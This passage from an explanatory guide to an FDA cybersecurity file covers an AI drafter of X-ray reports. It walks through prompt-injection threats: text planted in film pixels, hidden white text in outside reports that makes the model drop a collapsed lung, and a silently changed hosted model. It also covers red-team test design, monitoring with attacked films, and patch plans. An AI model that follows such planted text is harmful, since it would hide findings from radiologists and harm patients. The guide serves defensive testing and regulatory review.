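| Text in the pixels | Easy, S4: high risk | Text detector; separate collapsed-lung detector | Difficult, S4: moderate risk |
| Text in an outside report | Very easy, S4: very high risk | Film-only findings that reports can't remove | Difficult, S4: moderate risk |
| Changed hosted model | Very easy, S5: very high risk | Dedicated copy that the supplier can't change alone; daily test | Near impossible, S5: moderate risk |

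Anyone with an image editor can add text to an X-ray image, but an attacker also needs a way to get the file into the archive. The first control is a program that checks the image for text and withholds the draft report if it finds anything except the usual left or right marker. Paul and colleagues' detector caught 83 percent of altered skin photographs, which might justify moving the attack's rating from "easy" to "average", but the risk would still be high in Todd's matrix.

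The manufacturer therefore adds a conventional classifier that detects collapsed lungs and can't follow written instructions. If it finds a collapse that the draft omits, ordinary software warns the radiologist. The attacker now has to fool both programs, perhaps by combining text with an adversarial perturbation, which takes expertise. This lowers the risk rating, but only for collapsed lungs. Small tumours have no separate detector, so they have their own row in the file, and their risk rating stays high until the manufacturer adds a control or removes that function.

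These controls have side effects. If the text detector wrongly flags 5 percent of clean films, a hospital that takes 200 films a day would get no draft for ten of them. If one of those films is urgent, it must not sit in a queue waiting for a draft. FDA wants manufacturers to check that a security control doesn't create a new safety risk. For example, erasing all writing from films would also erase the marker that the radiologist uses to tell left from right.

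**Text in an outside report.** A patient forwarding a letter could add white text to it without any technical knowledge. The drafter enforces the constraint from STPA-Sec by calling the model twice. The first call contains only the film and returns a checklist of findings. The second adds the earlier reports and returns the draft. Ordinary software then compares the two and restores any finding that the second call dropped. This works because the first call doesn't include the reports. It would not protect against text in the film's pixels, which would reach the model in both calls.

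A false report could still make a new collapse sound old and harmless. That risk has its own rating in the file, and the software allows the word "unchanged" only if the hospital has the earlier film for comparison. An outside report could also add a disease that the patient doesn't have, so the screen labels any finding absent from the film-only checklist as "from an earlier report".

**A changed hosted model.** The supplier could cause this harm through a routine upgrade, without an attacker, and it would reach every hospital at once. Mondaq suggests that contracts with model suppliers may need to cover notice of changes, access to the information needed for validation, monitoring, version control and responsibility for problems. Those terms might raise the rating to "difficult", but the matrix would still give a high risk at S5. The manufacturer therefore pays for a dedicated copy that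 the supplier can't replace without its approval. Changing that copy unnoticed would require highly restricted access.

All three threats end at moderate risk, partly because that is the lowest rating the matrix allows for S4 or S5, however hard the attack becomes. A moderate rating therefore isn't enough to justify accepting a risk. For each threat, the manufacturer also has to explain in the file why the remaining risk of patient harm is controlled.

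### Designing the test

Each control has a number that links it to a written requirement and a test. For example, control C2 is the film-only checklist, requirement R14 is that the final draft must include every finding on that checklist, and test T2 checks whether planted text can make the draft omit one.

For T2, the testers collect films of collapsed lungs from 300 different patients. They run each film through the finished drafter twice, once with the patient's genuine earlier reports and once with planted text added to those reports. They vary the wording, style and position of the planted text, include false statements as well as commands, and keep the examples secret from the developers.

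An attack succeeds if the drafter reports the collapse in the clean run but neither reports it nor gives a warning in the attacked run. If the clean run misses the collapse, the testers record an ordinary error and replace the film. A radiologist who doesn't know which run is which judges the results. The testers use another 300 films to test text in the pixels separately, because a good result for one route is weak evidence about the other.

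Suppose none of the 300 attacks through outside reports succeeds. If the true success rate is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^300 = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or just under 1 percent

Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a quick approximation. The bound is one-sided because the manufacturer only needs to know how high the rate could be.

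One percent sounds low, but an attacker may try more than once. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63, or 63 percent

So even if all 300 attempts fail, an attacker could still be likely to succeed within 100 tries. The table shows how slowly larger tests reduce this uncertainty.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on success rate | Chance of a success in 100 tries at that rate |
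|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 5,840 | 0.05% | 5% |

Using 300 different patients also matters. If the testers had instead tried ten wordings on each of 30 films, and the film alone determined whether an attack worked, they would have made only 30 independent attempts. The upper bound on the success rate would then be 9.5 percent, even though the testers could truthfully report no successes in 300 attempts.

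If one attack succeeds, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 percent. The developers will fix the fault and repeat the test, but they need 300 new cases to bring the bound back to 1 percent. Passing the original 300 isn't enough, because the developers now know which attack to stop.

### When the attacker learns

Both the 1 percent bound and the 63 percent chance assume that every attempt has the same probability of success and that one result doesn't affect the next. An attacker who studies each failure and changes his approach breaks this assumption. If attempt *k* succeeds with probability *p*ₖ, given that all earlier attempts failed, the chance of at least one success in 100 is

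1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₁₀₀)

Suppose the attacker's success rate is 1 percent for the first 50 attempts, and he then learns enough to raise it to 5 percent. The chance of at least one success is then about 95 percent instead of 63 percent. Once he finds wording that works reliably, he can reuse it on other patients.

Dependence between attempts can also make 63 percent too high, as it probably would have for GPT-5.6 Sol. If one film in 100 is always vulnerable and the others never are, 100 attempts on a randomly chosen film have only a 1 percent chance of at least one success.

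More fundamentally, the upper bound applies only to attacks like those the testers wrote, and an attacker can write something different after seeing how the product responds. Running 3,000 more tests in the same styles would tighten the bound without extending it to other kinds of attack.

The file therefore includes a second test, in which three outside specialists get a copy of the drafter for 20 working days. They can see every draft and warning, and can change their approach at any time. They report what worked, how long it took and what access they needed. They don't report a success rate, because their attempts are meant to build on one another. If they hide a collapsed lung without triggering a warning, the manufacturer delays the release and reconsiders the rating. If they fail, "difficult" is a reasonable rating, though a team with more time might still succeed.

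The drafter can also limit how often one account resubmits nearly identical films, which makes it harder for an attacker to practice on it. This limit wouldn't hinder an attacker who had their own copy of the drafter.

### The SBOM entry

The manufacturer lists the hosted model in its software bill of materials, although the law doesn't clearly require this. All the values here are illustrative.

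| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Example Model Company |
| Component | ExampleVision, hosted vision-language model |
| Version | 4.2, dedicated copy created on 14 August 2026 |
| Unique identifier | Hash of the weights file, from the supplier |
| Relationship | The drafter depends on it for every report |
| Author and date of entry | Drafter's manufacturer, 1 October 2026 |
| Support | Actively maintained |
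| End of support | 31 December 2028 |
| Known vulnerability | May follow text planted in films or reports; see controls C1 and C2 |
| Missing information | Sources of training data; supplier's refusal attached |

FDA asks for the level of support and the end-of-support date in addition to the usual SBOM fields, and lets manufacturers put them in an addendum. The real entry should be machine-readable. The text detector, the collapsed-lung classifier and the program that opens image files each need their own entry. Since the manufacturer doesn't control the model's code, the submission should also include a plan for replacing the model if support ends.

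The supplier calculates the hash, so the manufacturer has to trust that the supplier used the file that is actually running. The daily test described below provides a separate check.

### Labelling, monitoring and repairs

The radiologist's manual contains this illustrative statement:

> This software reads writing in X-rays and earlier reports. False or hidden writing can make a draft wrong. Examine the X-ray before you read the draft. "Text found" means the software has not made a draft, so report the X-ray in your usual way. Findings marked "from an earlier report" may not be visible on this X-ray. Use "Report a problem" if a draft looks suspicious.

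None of the ratings above depends on this statement, because the manufacturer hasn't tested whether radiologists follow it.

**Monitoring signal.** Every night the manufacturer sends the same 60 attacked films to the hosted model, bypassing the drafter's other safeguards because they could hide a change in the model. Suppose the model normally follows the planted text in six of them, or 10 percent, and an alarm goes off at 14 or more. If the model hasn't changed, a false alarm would occur about once in 500 nights. If a new version followed planted text 30 percent of the time, the alarm would go off on the first night about nine times in ten. A smaller change could take much longer to detect.

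The manufacturer also counts "Text found" warnings for each clinic that sends films. A sudden cluster from one clinic would be worth a phone call, because it could come from someone practising an attack or from a new scanner that prints the patient's name on every image.

**Disclosure route.** The manufacturer's website gives a security address that anyone can use, customer or not. A member of staff replies within two working days. An automated message cannot close a report, as one did when Mindgard wrote to Doctronic. If the weakness is in the hosted model, the manufacturer also tells the supplier, because other medical products may use the same model. The manufacturer agrees a publication date with the researcher, normally within 90 days, and warns hospitals sooner if patients are at risk.

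**Patch plan.** The time limits are illustrative.

| Event | First response | Lasting repair |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text can hide an urgent finding without a warning | Switch off the affected input within 4 hours | Release a fix within 14 days, after new tests |
| A known weakness remains, but the controls work | Keep monitoring it | Include an improvement in the next quarterly update |
| The nightly alarm goes off | Stop using the model and investigate the same day | Restore the approved version or approve a new one |
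| The supplier announces the end of support | Begin testing a replacement | Switch at least three months before support ends |

If the fault involves outside reports, the drafter can stop reading them and continue with films alone until the fix is ready.

Part of the drafter runs on hospital computers, so some hospitals may install an update weeks after others. FDA recommends measuring the time from a patch's release to its installation, as far as the manufacturer knows it, and assessing each vulnerability in every version still in use.

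### What a reviewer should look for

A file can contain every document on FDA's list and still have serious gaps. In a file like this one, a reviewer should look for these failures:

- **Trusted reports.** The drawing treats earlier reports as safe because they come from the hospital's own record, though strangers may have written them.
- **Unsupported ratings.** Exploitability is low because nobody has reported an attack, or it falls after a control that has no test. Todd suggests filtering the risk table for threats without controls, and a reviewer can filter for controls without tests in the same way.
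- **Credit for human vigilance.** The manufacturer assumes that radiologists will notice hidden text but has never tested whether they do.
- **A flattering denominator.** The file reports no success in 300 attempts but leaves out the number of patients, the variety of attacks, or the earlier rounds in which some attacks worked.
- **No adaptive test.** The testers ran a fixed list of attacks and never had the chance to learn from the product's responses.
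- **A missing safety link.** The security team withholds drafts when it finds text, but the safety team hasn't considered what happens to urgent films.
- **Mismatched versions.** The SBOM lists model version 4.2, the outside specialists tested version 4.1, and the contract lets the supplier replace either without approval. The test results then describe a product that hospitals won't be using.
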